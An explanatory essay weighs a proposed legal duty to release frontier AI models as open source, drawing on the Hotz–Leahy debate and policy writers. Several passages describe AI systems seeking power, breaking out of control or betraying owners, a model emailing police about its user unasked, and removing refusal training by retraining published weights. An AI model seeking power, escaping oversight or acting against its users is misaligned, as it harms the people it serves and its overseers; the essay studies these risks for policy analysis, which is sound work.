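# Should Developers of the Most Advanced AI Be Forced to Release It as Open Source?

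## What forced release would mean, and how the argument arose

Forced release is a proposed legal duty on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence to publish the model, the methods they used to train it, or both. Today developers decide for themselves whether to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best-known models on their own servers and sell access to them, while Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have put models online for anyone to download. Supporters of a duty hope it would stop any one company or government from pulling far ahead in a technology that could bring its owner enormous power. Opponents expect it to give dangerous capabilities to everyone, including people who would use them to kill.

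The proposal concerns frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly, so the duty to release would keep shifting to newer and stronger systems.

### What goes into a frontier model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts as a large network of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. A training program runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

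*Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human expertise. Most of the argument about forced release concerns the components a developer needs to make the model.

Compute means hardware capacity, or the number of operations that the hardware performs to train or run a model. It is the one ingredient that no law can make a developer publish, because the hardware is physical. Nvidia and Google design the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. Electricity also limits supply. Nobel and colleagues report that in some regions a large new site waits five to seven years for a grid connection.

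The data includes separate datasets for the main training run, later refinement, recording which answers people prefer, and testing, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024). That framework came out of a February 2024 meeting of more than forty researchers and practitioners, held by Mozilla and Columbia University. The code also has separate parts, including training code, which contains the procedure by which the model learns, and inference code, which runs the finished weights on a user's request.

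Training know-how is less tangible. It covers the methods, settings and practical experience that let one developer train a better model than another on the same hardware, such as knowing which data to mix in what proportions or what to do when a run costing millions starts to go wrong. Some of it is recorded in training code and internal documents, but the rest is in people's heads, so companies try to keep those people from taking it to competitors. Nobel and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind requires some senior researchers to take a year of paid leave before they can work for a competitor.

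A company that hosts its own model adds further layers between the weights and the public, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see), filters on requests and answers, and logs of what people do. A person who downloads the weights and runs them at home can leave all of these out, and the developer can't later patch or recall that copy.

### What each kind of release hands over

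The phrase "open source" covers very different amounts of giving away. The table sets out the main degrees.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What they can do with it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | A chat page or a programming interface | Send requests and read the answers, for as long as the developer allows it | Weights, code, data, know-how |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with limits on use | Run and adapt the model on their own hardware | Usually training code, data and know-how |
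| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, with few or no limits | Run, alter, pass on and sell the model | Often the training data, training code and know-how |
| Open source AI | Weights, code and the information needed to rebuild the model | Study and modify it, and rebuild it if they have the compute | Compute and unwritten experience |
| Published training methods | The recipe without the finished model | Train a comparable model if they have the compute and data | The weights, compute and unwritten experience |

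Meta's Llama 3.1 belongs in the second row. Its licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and a further policy lists forbidden uses. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on much looser terms, which explicitly allow distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities).

Nobel and colleagues consider permissively licensed weights necessary but not sufficient for real openness. Policymakers tend to overlook this distinction. Nobel and colleagues point out that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

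The confusion is understandable, because a trained model has no exact equivalent of source code. In ordinary software, the source code is the text that a programmer edits, and publishing it gives others nearly everything they need. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the dataset should count as the source code of the weights, or whether the weights themselves are what people would want to modify, and they leave the question open. They sort earlier attempts at a definition into those that treat openness as a gradient, as a score, and as a plain yes or no. Any of these will do for a voluntary release, but a legal duty needs a yes-or-no definition, because a court must be able to decide whether a developer complied. Basdevant and colleagues deliberately do not provide the list of requirements that a legislature would want to borrow.

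### Permission, encouragement and duty

People in this debate mix up three claims: that the law should allow developers to release their models, that governments should encourage them to, and that governments should require them to.

Legislators have mostly fought over whether to allow open release. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certification and monitoring after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met those requirements, because they lose control of copies once the weights are public. The European Union's AI Act encourages open release by regulating certain models more lightly when their developers publish the weights under an open licence.

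Forcing release is a much bigger step, and evidence for the milder claims doesn't carry over to it. If the open models of the past few years have done more good than harm, that would be a decent argument for continuing to allow them. But developers who release voluntarily choose which models to release and when, and can hold back one that frightened their own testers. A duty to release would remove that choice, so the models released voluntarily are a safer selection than a duty would produce.

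Developers of ordinary software are obliged to publish their code in one case, when they build on code under a "copyleft" licence and distribute the result. Such licences, including the GNU General Public License, require them to share their own version on the same terms. Developers accept this obligation by choosing to use the code, whereas forced release would bind developers who had made no such agreement.

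The effects of forced release also depend on what developers must publish. If they must publish weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use the model's abilities, including people who could never have trained it, but the weights do not come with instructions for making the next model. If developers must publish training methods, far fewer people can use what is released, because the methods require a frontier developer's supply of chips. Those who have the chips may use the methods repeatedly to build future models, so this duty would mostly narrow the gap between organisations that are already large.

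Neither duty would require developers to share hardware. Basdevant and colleagues, writing about openness in general, point out that adapting a large model to a new field takes a substantial investment in chips, so well-resourced laboratories can keep much of their influence even when the model is free.

### The debate between Hotz and Leahy

The case for compulsion came up almost by accident in August 2023, during a ninety-minute debate between George Hotz and Connor Leahy on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Hotz was a hacker famous for breaking the locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, and had since founded Tiny Corp, one of the topics in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, but had also worked in open research. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, an interview about AI and open source software, the host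 introduces him as one of the founders of EleutherAI, a collective of AI researchers.

Hotz spoke first, about who would hold power. He expected the amount of intelligence in the world to keep rising whatever governments did, short of a catastrophe, but thought politics could still affect how it was distributed. On a chicken farm, he said, one man rules a great many chickens because he is smarter than they are. Hotz was scared of a small group owning a superintelligent machine while he had none, not of living among such machines. If the authorities restricted open source AI or reserved compute for trusted people, he thought he would be in the same position as the chickens.

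Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the wrong hands would be horrible, possibly worse than extinction, but he doubted that anyone would manage to control one. Alignment, the technical problem of making a very capable system respect human wishes, remained unsolved, and until somebody solved it he expected such systems to deal with one another and ignore people. He was also the more hopeful of the two about politics, since he saw coordination as a technology that people can improve.

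About thirty-five minutes in, they turned to limits on compute. Leahy had proposed a temporary cap on the total number of operations, and Hotz accepted the principle but thought the number far too low. Hotz wasn't worried about a model on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but he would worry about a training run that used a whole civilisation's worth of computation in a day. Leahy defended the low number partly out of caution, since everyone's life might be at stake. He also suspected that current methods waste so much compute that a better algorithm could reach dangerous abilities on hardware already in use.

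Basdevant and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act singles out training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that the US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Runs above these thresholds faced extra scrutiny but were not forbidden, whereas Leahy wanted a ceiling.

An hour into the debate, Hotz countered with a proposal to cap each organisation's share of the world's compute rather than set an absolute limit. He borrowed the idea of a "51 percent attack" from cryptocurrency, where anyone who controls most of a network's computing power can override the other participants. He said no organisation should hold 51% of the world's compute, then suggested the limit might be as low as 20%. He especially wanted to stop any single training run from using a large part of the total.

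An absolute cap on compute stops everyone at the same point, however much hardware the world builds. A cap on each organisation's share of the world's compute rises as more hardware is built, so AI can keep improving without limit as long as no one dominates. With a 20% cap, it would take at least five organisations to hold all the world's compute, and at least three would have to combine to get a majority.

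Leahy called this a sensible way to think, on two assumptions. The first was that software is fungible, meaning that all actors have equally good AI software and differ only in compute. The second was an "offense defense balance", meaning that a given gain in capability would not help attackers more than defenders.

A little algebra shows why a cap on hardware needs the assumption about software. Let actor *i* hold compute *C<sub>i</sub>* and run software of efficiency *s<sub>i</sub>*. The product is the actor's effective compute:

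*E<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* × *C<sub>i</sub>*

A regulator counting chips measures *C<sub>i</sub>*, but what the actor can do depends on *E<sub>i</sub>*. If everyone's software is equally efficient, *s* cancels out, each actor's share of effective compute equals its share of the hardware, and Hotz's cap does what he wanted. But if one organisation has the full 20% of the hardware and software four times as efficient as everyone else's, it has 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units of effective compute. The rest of the world combined also has 0.8, so the organisation holds half the total. With a tenfold advantage it has 2 units against 0.8, or about 71%. This is only a sketch, since efficiency is surely not a single number. A few minutes later, Hotz allowed that somebody might find a tenfold improvement but said it would not shift the balance of power very much, though on this arithmetic it would give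 an organisation at his cap a majority of the world's effective compute.

Leahy denied that software is fungible. He said he had trained very large models and knew many of the secret tricks. He also said that some developers have a very large advantage in software and that open source was far behind.

Hotz most likely then made the proposal: "Maybe we should force it to be open source." The machine-made transcript places this line in Leahy's turn, but it merges the two voices in several places. The next speaker treats the suggestion as the other man's and concedes that it is a "very legitimate consequence" of what he himself has just said. Leahy had just described the secret tricks, so the reply was probably his.

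Leahy granted that the conclusion followed from his premise but did not endorse it. He immediately raised a second objection, that more than a hundred actors already have enough compute to break the world if they get the right software.

Nobody returned to the idea of a legal duty. Leahy asked what would happen if he and Hotz discovered a powerful algorithm in a basement and posted it on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Hotz said mostly good things would happen, and that he would post it at once because otherwise federal agents would come and take it. He accepted that some murderous people would get it too, and compared it with Signal, an encrypted messaging service that terrorists use along with everyone else. Leahy then brought up an imaginary doomsday weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen, to find out whether Hotz would still favour distribution if attack were stronger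 than defence. Hotz still thought many competing AI systems would hold one another in check, and the two ended in friendly disagreement.

By then, Hotz had argued that developers should be free to publish their models and that they should choose to. If the nine words were his, he had also suggested that they should be required to, but he had not argued for it. In its own summary of the debate, Machine Learning Street Talk reports that he favours open-sourcing AI, but it does not mention compulsion.

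Neither man said whether "it" meant the weights or the training methods. Leahy's complaint was about tricks used in training, so a remedy would have to include the methods. Publishing only the weights would let everyone run the resulting model while the tricks stayed secret. The two men also didn't discuss who would enforce the duty or how soon after training it would apply.

### Four questions that decide the matter

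The effect of forced release depends on how much of the leading developers' advantage is secret and how long it stays secret. A partial measure of this is the catch-up lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. If the lag is short, most of what a duty to publish would release would soon have been available anyway.

Hotz's cap needs actors to be close to equal, but sharing the same software might not achieve this, because organisations also differ in hardware, data and staff. Better software also raises everyone's effective compute at once, so it could make actors more equal while pushing many more of them past the harm threshold, the level of effective compute above which an actor could cause a catastrophe, by intent or by accident.

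One question is whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more. The useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Timing may matter too, since a developer could give the model to selected defenders before anyone else, an approach called defender-first release.

Developers legally required to release their models as open source might spend less on training, move to another country, keep their models just below the threshold for a frontier model, or hand over documents that satisfy the statute but contain nothing useful.

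## The case for forcing release

Nobody in the debate defended forced release at any length, and few people have since. Anyone making the case for it has to draw on writers who defend open release in general, most of whom want only a right to publish, or public money for those who publish. They worry about a few companies holding too much power, about models that outsiders can't inspect, and about customers who depend on a provider's goodwill.

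### Concentrated power

Hotz told Leahy that he saw alignment as more a political problem than a technical one. He argued that Google and OpenAI had no loyalty to him, but that a computer he owned, running software he controlled, would serve his interests. He expected a great deal of machine-made spam and manipulation, and thought his best defence would be an AI in his own room, working to protect him.

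Leahy asked whether Hotz, given enough money and time, could make an open model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Hotz said no. He said he could build a system that was loyal to him, but not one that nobody could exploit, and that a weaker intelligence would never be able to stand up to a stronger one.

This admission is a stronger argument for forced release than the chicken farm. If a weaker AI can't protect its owner from a stronger one, an open model that trails the best closed model by a year offers little protection, and Hotz needs the frontier model itself or something close to it. He thought an AI a hundred times smarter than today's would take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Azure was already running a very powerful AI to check its security.

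Jeremy Howard (2023) raised a similar fear through a different argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore end up keeping the public away from the model itself and letting them use only a narrow service built on it. The company's staff will still have the full model and can retrain it for new purposes, study its inner workings and use it to help build its successor, so their advantage grows with each generation.

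Howard expects everyone else who cares about money or power to try to get the weights, which are easy to copy. He predicts some will use blackmail, bribery or theft, and others will get jobs with the developers. He fears that the strongest technology will belong to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and he thinks such groups could become more powerful than any state.

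A secret that leaks so easily seems a weak basis for a monopoly. Howard answers that the leaks would reach spies and criminals while law-abiding people went without. Rising costs have since strengthened his case. In 2023 he estimated that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, written in July 2026, puts the full cost in the billions. Far fewer organisations can afford to avoid dependence by training their own model at that price. Howard supports his prediction about groups stronger than states with just a broad remark about how large differences in power have ended in the past.

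Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses unequal access to technology in general in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). He suggests that people who fear only the rich will get life extension or genetic enhancement should back such technologies on condition that the developers publish them. Anyone in any country could then use the technology and learn to produce it, and outsiders could check the maker's claims.

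If made law, Buterin's condition would be very close to forced release, since developers would have to build in the open or not build at all. But he offers it as a norm for the public to adopt, and his views on frontier AI fit awkwardly with the case for forced release. He includes superintelligent AI on a short list of things he would not push forward, along with weapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous. He suggests that the right answer may be not to develop a technology that would let everyone abuse everyone else. In an earlier version of his view, reported in CoinGape's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Advocates Open Source AI*, the counterweight to corporate and military AI was a supply of open models small enough for consumer hardware, which are well short of the frontier.

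### Seizure by the state

Hotz also wanted to publish because he expected federal agents to seize any algorithm kept secret in a basement. On this view, either everyone has the discovery or only the state does.

Leahy asked which was more likely to kill us, the government or the small fringe of technology enthusiasts who openly want AI to replace humanity. Hotz answered that the government was more likely to kill everyone, and the fringe was more likely to kill a large majority. He said that killing everybody is very hard and would take deliberate malice. He also thought that a world government keeping people docile by stimulating their brains would be worse than a war that killed everyone. His preference for publication depends heavily on that ranking, so someone who thinks the war would be worse has much less reason to share that preference.

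Events in 2026 have made the state's interest in the best models more plausible. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash* describes a contract dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology, in which the company maintained that its tools should not power fully autonomous weapons. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning both companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. A contract dispute and a blog post fall far short of a government seizing a model by force, but they suggest that a government may not leave the best models alone indefinitely.

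Publishing would stop the state from being the only owner, though the state would still get a copy. But the government Hotz distrusts would have to enforce a legal duty to publish. Officials might well learn of a new model before the public did, and they could exempt military systems or classify a discovery. Hotz's plan was for the discoverer to post the algorithm before any official had heard of it, which no statute can reproduce. He makes a good argument for a right to publish immediately, but it is rather weak support for a legal duty.

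### What outsiders can check

Researchers who test a model through a hosted service see only answers that the company's system prompt and filters have shaped. The company can also change the model between tests or close the researchers' account.

With the weights on their own machines, researchers can bypass the filters, keep one version of the model fixed and repeat an experiment on it as often as they like. They can record its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, and study them for signs of what the model is doing. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) to find out which abilities its refusal training had masked.

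Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), lists faults that such work might uncover before a business relies on a model. The model might repeat foreign propaganda, plant hidden weaknesses in the code it writes, or email the police about its user without permission.

David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, says in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that "an explanation is not an audit". He says the reasons a model gives for its answers are a plausible story and not a record of the computation. He adds that a customer who gets a different answer to the same question next year can't tell whether the world changed or the vendor did.

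Siegel also finds weights alone insufficient, calling them "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". To find out why a model has a bias or a hidden weakness, researchers need the training data and the code that built it. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, the computer scientist James Landay similarly says that people can learn from open weights whether they can run a model, but need open source to learn whether they can trust it and build on it. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites the example of Pythia, a model that EleutherAI built to help researchers better understand how such systems work. If the scrutiny argument justifies any duty, then, it justifies the most demanding one, which would require developers to give every competitor their data and methods along with the finished model.

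It is less clear that the whole public needs this access. Siegel relies on the history of ordinary software, where a worldwide community finds and fixes faults that a secretive company would miss. But almost nobody can read weights the way a volunteer can read source code, so extra reviewers add less. A few dozen auditors with full access inside the company could run every experiment described above, though they would lack the range of expertise that Howard hopes to draw on, and whoever chose them might choose badly. Those are reasons to give many more researchers access, which is a much smaller step than giving it to everybody.

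### Dependence on a provider

Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, describes a policy that Anthropic adopted in mid-2026. When users seemed to be training competing systems, the company could quietly make its model's answers worse. Researchers objected that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski is bothered that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can do leading work only with the consent of a few firms.

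Brooks uses the term "digital feudalism" for businesses and public agencies renting AI from a handful of companies. He points out that a hosted service can see whatever its customers send, so they have to trust its promise of privacy. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to rely on that promise. It can also adapt the model to its own work. Many developers already adapt open models, and by August 2025 they had shared over 38,000 variants of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker goes bankrupt or loses interest, a benefit that Buterin stresses for technology of every kind.

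In *Reframing Impact*, Meredith Whittaker (2026), president of the messaging service Signal, thinks much of this independence is an illusion. In her view, open source AI offers "rhetorical reassurance" about a concentrated industry but can't deliver what it promises, because the big platform companies still own the infrastructure. Her objection applies less to the hospital with its own machines than to a start-up that rents a cloud company's chips to run a free model.

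Even if the independence argument is right, it doesn't require every frontier developer to release its models. A customer who wants to leave a provider needs only one good open model to switch to. Brooks says that model must be as capable as the closed ones if useful applications come to depend on frontier abilities. Siegel thinks much of what the world needs doesn't require frontier models. Either way, a government could pay for an open model instead of forcing developers to release their closed ones.

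### From a right to a duty

Buterin has come closest to making the case for forced release. In July 2025 he praised copyleft licences for spreading technology without top-down enforcement, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*. By December he wanted governments to act. CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* quotes his essay "Balance of Power" as proposing to "mandate more diffusion". He thinks large organisations used to slow down as they grew and leak ideas to rivals, but that automation and proprietary systems have weakened both effects.

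Buterin's methods are milder than his slogan. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* lists common technical standards (such as the European Union's rule on USB-C chargers), an end to non-compete agreements, and products that plug into a dominant platform without its owner's permission. CryptoNewz also describes a proposed tax that rises with how proprietary a technology is and falls to zero if the owner open-sources it. Companies could still keep their technology closed by paying the tax, and the one with the most valuable model would have the strongest reason to do so.

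| Writer | What the writer wants | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hotz | Open publication of AI, with one passing line about forcing it that is probably his | Permission and encouragement |
| Howard | Rules on risky uses instead of licences for developers, and support for open models | Permission and encouragement |
| Buterin, August 2025 | A public norm of backing some technologies only if they are open | Encouragement |
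| Buterin, December 2025 | Standards, taxes and other measures that spread technology | Compulsion in places, but no duty to publish frontier models |
| Brooks | Release allowed by default and promoted, with compulsory outside testing if necessary | Permission and encouragement |
| Konwinski | A well-funded research commons, and not "openness at all costs" | Encouragement |
| Siegel | Grants for open AI, and openness by default for AI built with public money | Encouragement, with a condition on public funds |
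| Chatham House | Light rules for open models and more public investment | Permission and encouragement |

An advocate of compulsion would tell these writers that their remedies don't cover the models they fear most. Companies' recent behaviour supports that argument. According to Brooks, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years, in August 2025 and followed it two days later with GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. Meta, long the loudest American supporter of open models, delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" to itself. Yet Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* names balance of power as the foundation of safety. By July 2026, Siegel was describing the frontier models as completely closed and the openness of the rest as a favour that companies could withdraw.

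This will probably last, because the further a model is ahead of its rivals, the more its owner gains by keeping it closed. Companies therefore tend to release models that no longer give them much of an advantage. If Hotz is right that a weaker AI can't stand up to a stronger one, voluntarily releasing these models won't correct the imbalance. Konwinski's research commons wouldn't either, since he concedes that even a well-resourced commons won't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. This is the best argument for a legal duty to release, and it succeeds if publication would restore the balance and no milder measure could.

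Forced release would restore less of the balance of power between AI developers and everyone else than the argument needs. A duty to publish that applied when a company launched a product would miss models the company kept for its own use, and Howard feared that insiders would use the full model to build the next one. The duty would therefore have to apply at the end of training. Even then, the developer would have had the model first and could already be working on its successor, and whoever owned the most compute would benefit most from the published copy.

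Gentler measures each deal with part of the problem. Outside audits would meet most of the demand for scrutiny. Brooks himself would accept a rule requiring developers to obtain independent evaluations before release and share the findings with government testing institutes in the United States or Britain. But a company that passed its audit would still have sole possession of its model and could still pull far ahead of everyone else.

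Competition law can be used against concentrated ownership of frontier models. Chatham House treats the decentralisation of AI as comparable to antitrust policy, and notes that Britain's competition regulator was already warning about the market for these models in April 2024. Authorities can block a merger, make a dominant company supply its rivals or break it up. But splitting one laboratory in two produces only two owners of a frontier model, whereas Hotz wanted a great many, and competition cases often take years.

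Public ownership would replace the private owner altogether. The plan in Schneier on Security separates product development from running the computers, and has Congress oversee product development much as it oversees the national laboratories. Hotz would see this as little different from federal agents at the door. Buterin, arguing more carefully, doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and ran a large secret programme anyway. He adds that a national gatekeeper may have reason to treat its own citizens equally but has no mandate to share with other countries.

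The alternatives to forced release are weakest at addressing international concerns. Oversight by an American auditor, judge or agency does nothing for a Kenyan who fears American dominance, whereas published weights would reach Kenya the same day. But the weights would also reach everyone the Kenyan has reason to fear, and Buterin advised considering not building technologies with that problem.

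## The case against forcing release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can get every copy back. Most opponents of forced release start from that fact, because it would make a mistake permanent. Leahy instead worries about what a very capable model might do on its own once anyone with the hardware can run it.

### A release cannot be undone

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the founding statement of the first objection in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that open source had brought large net benefits in ordinary software and in most AI up to that point, and they thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme dangers. They were worried about later models, which might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. For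 some of these, they argued, the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits, "at least initially".

When something goes wrong, a developer that hosts its own model can close an account, filter a type of request or take the model offline. Seger and colleagues point out that an open release has no "undo" function. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it, and people exploiting the flaw have the most reason to keep the old copy.

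Safeguards are also weak once a model's weights are published. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals. In 2023, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still list it among the main risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and add that one person who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else. Retraining a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident, too. Testing the hosted version therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well after release. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess what a model could do after hostile retraining before deciding whether to publish it.

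Tse and colleagues have no obvious reason to exaggerate any of this. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models, and the others work for Concordia AI, an AI safety group. They call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again. They conclude that the threshold for concern about dangerous capabilities should be lower when a developer plans to publish the weights. But they also note that running and retraining the largest open models takes a great deal of compute and skill, which limits serious misuse at the frontier mostly to well-resourced groups. This makes lone criminals somewhat less of a concern, but it does little to reduce the risk from hostile states.

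Even so, Tse and colleagues are not persuaded that developers should keep frontier models closed. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, both for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk and for the urgency of dealing with misuse. Someone who holds both views will want to examine each model before deciding whether to release it, but a duty to publish would commit developers to release before anyone had examined the model.

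Seger and colleagues accept that a model too dangerous to release today may become safe to release later, as society's defences improve. A law could try to allow for this by requiring release after a fixed delay, such as a year, but the delay might end before the defences are ready.

### Comparing a release with what is already public

The usual reply is that people overestimate how much a release adds to the risk. In late 2023, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, published in computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, summarised a policy brief written with colleagues at Stanford. The brief argued that others had overstated the evidence that open models increase biological and cyber risks, but it found clear harm from sexual images of children and of people who hadn't consented.

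They also thought governments could often act more effectively by targeting something other than the model. For example, the website CivitAI let users offer bounties for fake pornography of real people, and a government could target the bounties without restricting open models in general. They supported work on early warning signs of new dangers, but advised caution about restricting open models before there was evidence.

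This argument about marginal risk is a good defence of the right to publish. Developers have mostly published models that trailed the best closed ones, so each release added fairly little to what people could already do. But forced release would apply to the most capable model in existence, whose abilities the public could previously use only through a service with filters and logs, if at all. The marginal risk then depends on the gap between that model and the best open one, which is widest when a developer has just made an unusual leap.

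A supporter of forced release could answer that open developers would soon have caught up anyway, so the duty would only bring the risk forward by a few months. This is a fair answer if the lag is short. A supporter could also point out that under a permanent duty the previous frontier model is always public, so each release adds only a small advance in capability. But many small advances can still add up to a public model that exceeds the harm threshold, and a regulator who compared each release only with the last one might approve them all.

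### Releasing something nobody can control

Unlike the concern about misuse, Leahy's objection applies even when users have good intentions, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI system care about people.

Leahy explained the danger with an example from chess. A chess program will trade a pawn for a queen, even though queens aren't its goal, because a queen gives it more options. Energy, resources and staying switched on are useful in the same way for almost any goal, so Leahy expects a strong enough system to pursue them without being asked to. Hotz at first attributed the human desire for power to evolution, which AI hasn't been through, but he later accepted that some powerful systems would seek power.

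Earlier in the debate, Leahy had asked Hotz to imagine that the two of them had trained a very capable system on a small computer and that it immediately began to break out. Neither man means any harm in this scenario. Publishing the method would let anyone with enough hardware try the same experiment, and Leahy thought more than a hundred actors already had that hardware.

Some simple arithmetic shows why he cares about the number. Suppose each actor has a probability *p* of starting an uncontrollable system in a given year, and that the actors' chances are independent. With *N* actors, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

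1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each actor with access to a model independently has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is invented, and real actors would not be independent, because they copy one another's mistakes and precautions. But careful actors can't cancel out the risk that careless ones add, and forced release gives no one a way to keep careless actors out.

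Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, discussed a related danger in a 2016 email, part of which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The danger arises only if there is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability too quickly for people to respond, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If both hold, publishing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. That person can use the published research to make up for a lack of skill and can save time by skipping the safety work, so the takeoff may be over before a more careful developer finishes.

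The passage describes what would follow from a hard takeoff without predicting one. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy at the time because it helped with recruitment. He was writing about sharing "the science", so his argument counts against requiring developers to publish their training methods, even if they keep the weights private. A reader may suspect that the company would have found secrecy convenient anyway.

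Leahy thought a hard takeoff unlikely but couldn't rule it out. He said it might happen if someone stumbled on an algorithm efficient enough to run human-level AI on a mobile phone. Hotz couldn't see it happening. He believed software improves at about the same speed as hardware, said a millionfold jump would shock him, and had learned from running a company that turning a discovery into a product takes years. If Hotz is right, people would have time to react to a dangerous system, but they would still need a way to stop it.

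There is little direct evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely, so this part of the case against forced release rests on reasoning. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open weights make it worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But they also say that developers can't see what people do with a model after publishing it. An alarming failure on a private computer might never become public, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

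### Whether many AI systems would hold one another back

Hotz thought other AI systems would stop a dangerous one. When Leahy described the system breaking out of their computer, Hotz objected that the world would contain lots of other powerful AIs that would resist it. He compared this to his own pursuit of power, which he said other people constantly try to thwart. If he alone became a hundred times smarter, he would get what he wanted, but if everyone did, they would obstruct him just as they do now.

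He thought these systems didn't have to be good and could be as inconsistent as people, as long as there were many of them pulling society in different directions. He joked that if the liberals decided to wipe everyone out, the conservatives would strongly oppose it.

The arithmetic above leaves this out, because it counts dangerous systems and not disasters. Let *q* be the probability that such a system gets past all the others. The yearly risk of disaster becomes:

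1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Hotz in effect claims that *q* falls as *N* rises. Suppose that with five actors nobody can stop a runaway system, so *q* is 1 and the risk is about 5%. With a hundred actors, the risk stays at 5% only if *q* drops to about one in twenty, which means the other systems would have to stop about nineteen of every twenty runaways.

Leahy doubted that a stalemate among AIs would protect people, because he expected the systems to ignore humans whether they fought each other or cooperated. Horses did badly once people stopped using them for transport, even though no one conspired against them. On this view, even if *q* were zero and every takeover attempt failed, humans could still lose everything they depend on.

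He also asked how adding more powerful fighters to an unstable world would make it more stable. Hotz replied that the world had become very stable over the past century and that this scared him, which expressed a preference but didn't answer the question. Hotz later admitted that he couldn't stop his own AI if it decided to betray him, and said he planned to treat it as a friend and hope for the best.

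*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay inviting applications for Foresight Institute grants, makes a more careful case for having many systems. It warns that a single controller would be a single point of failure, would test its own AI less for deception, and might tempt rivals to attack before it became too strong. But the essay also lists the dangers of having many powerful systems, including repeated takeover attempts and the spread of dangerous weapons. It proposes building checks deliberately. Engineers could divide software into isolated parts, each with only the access it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't gain access to the rest. AI assistants could negotiate agreements for their owners.

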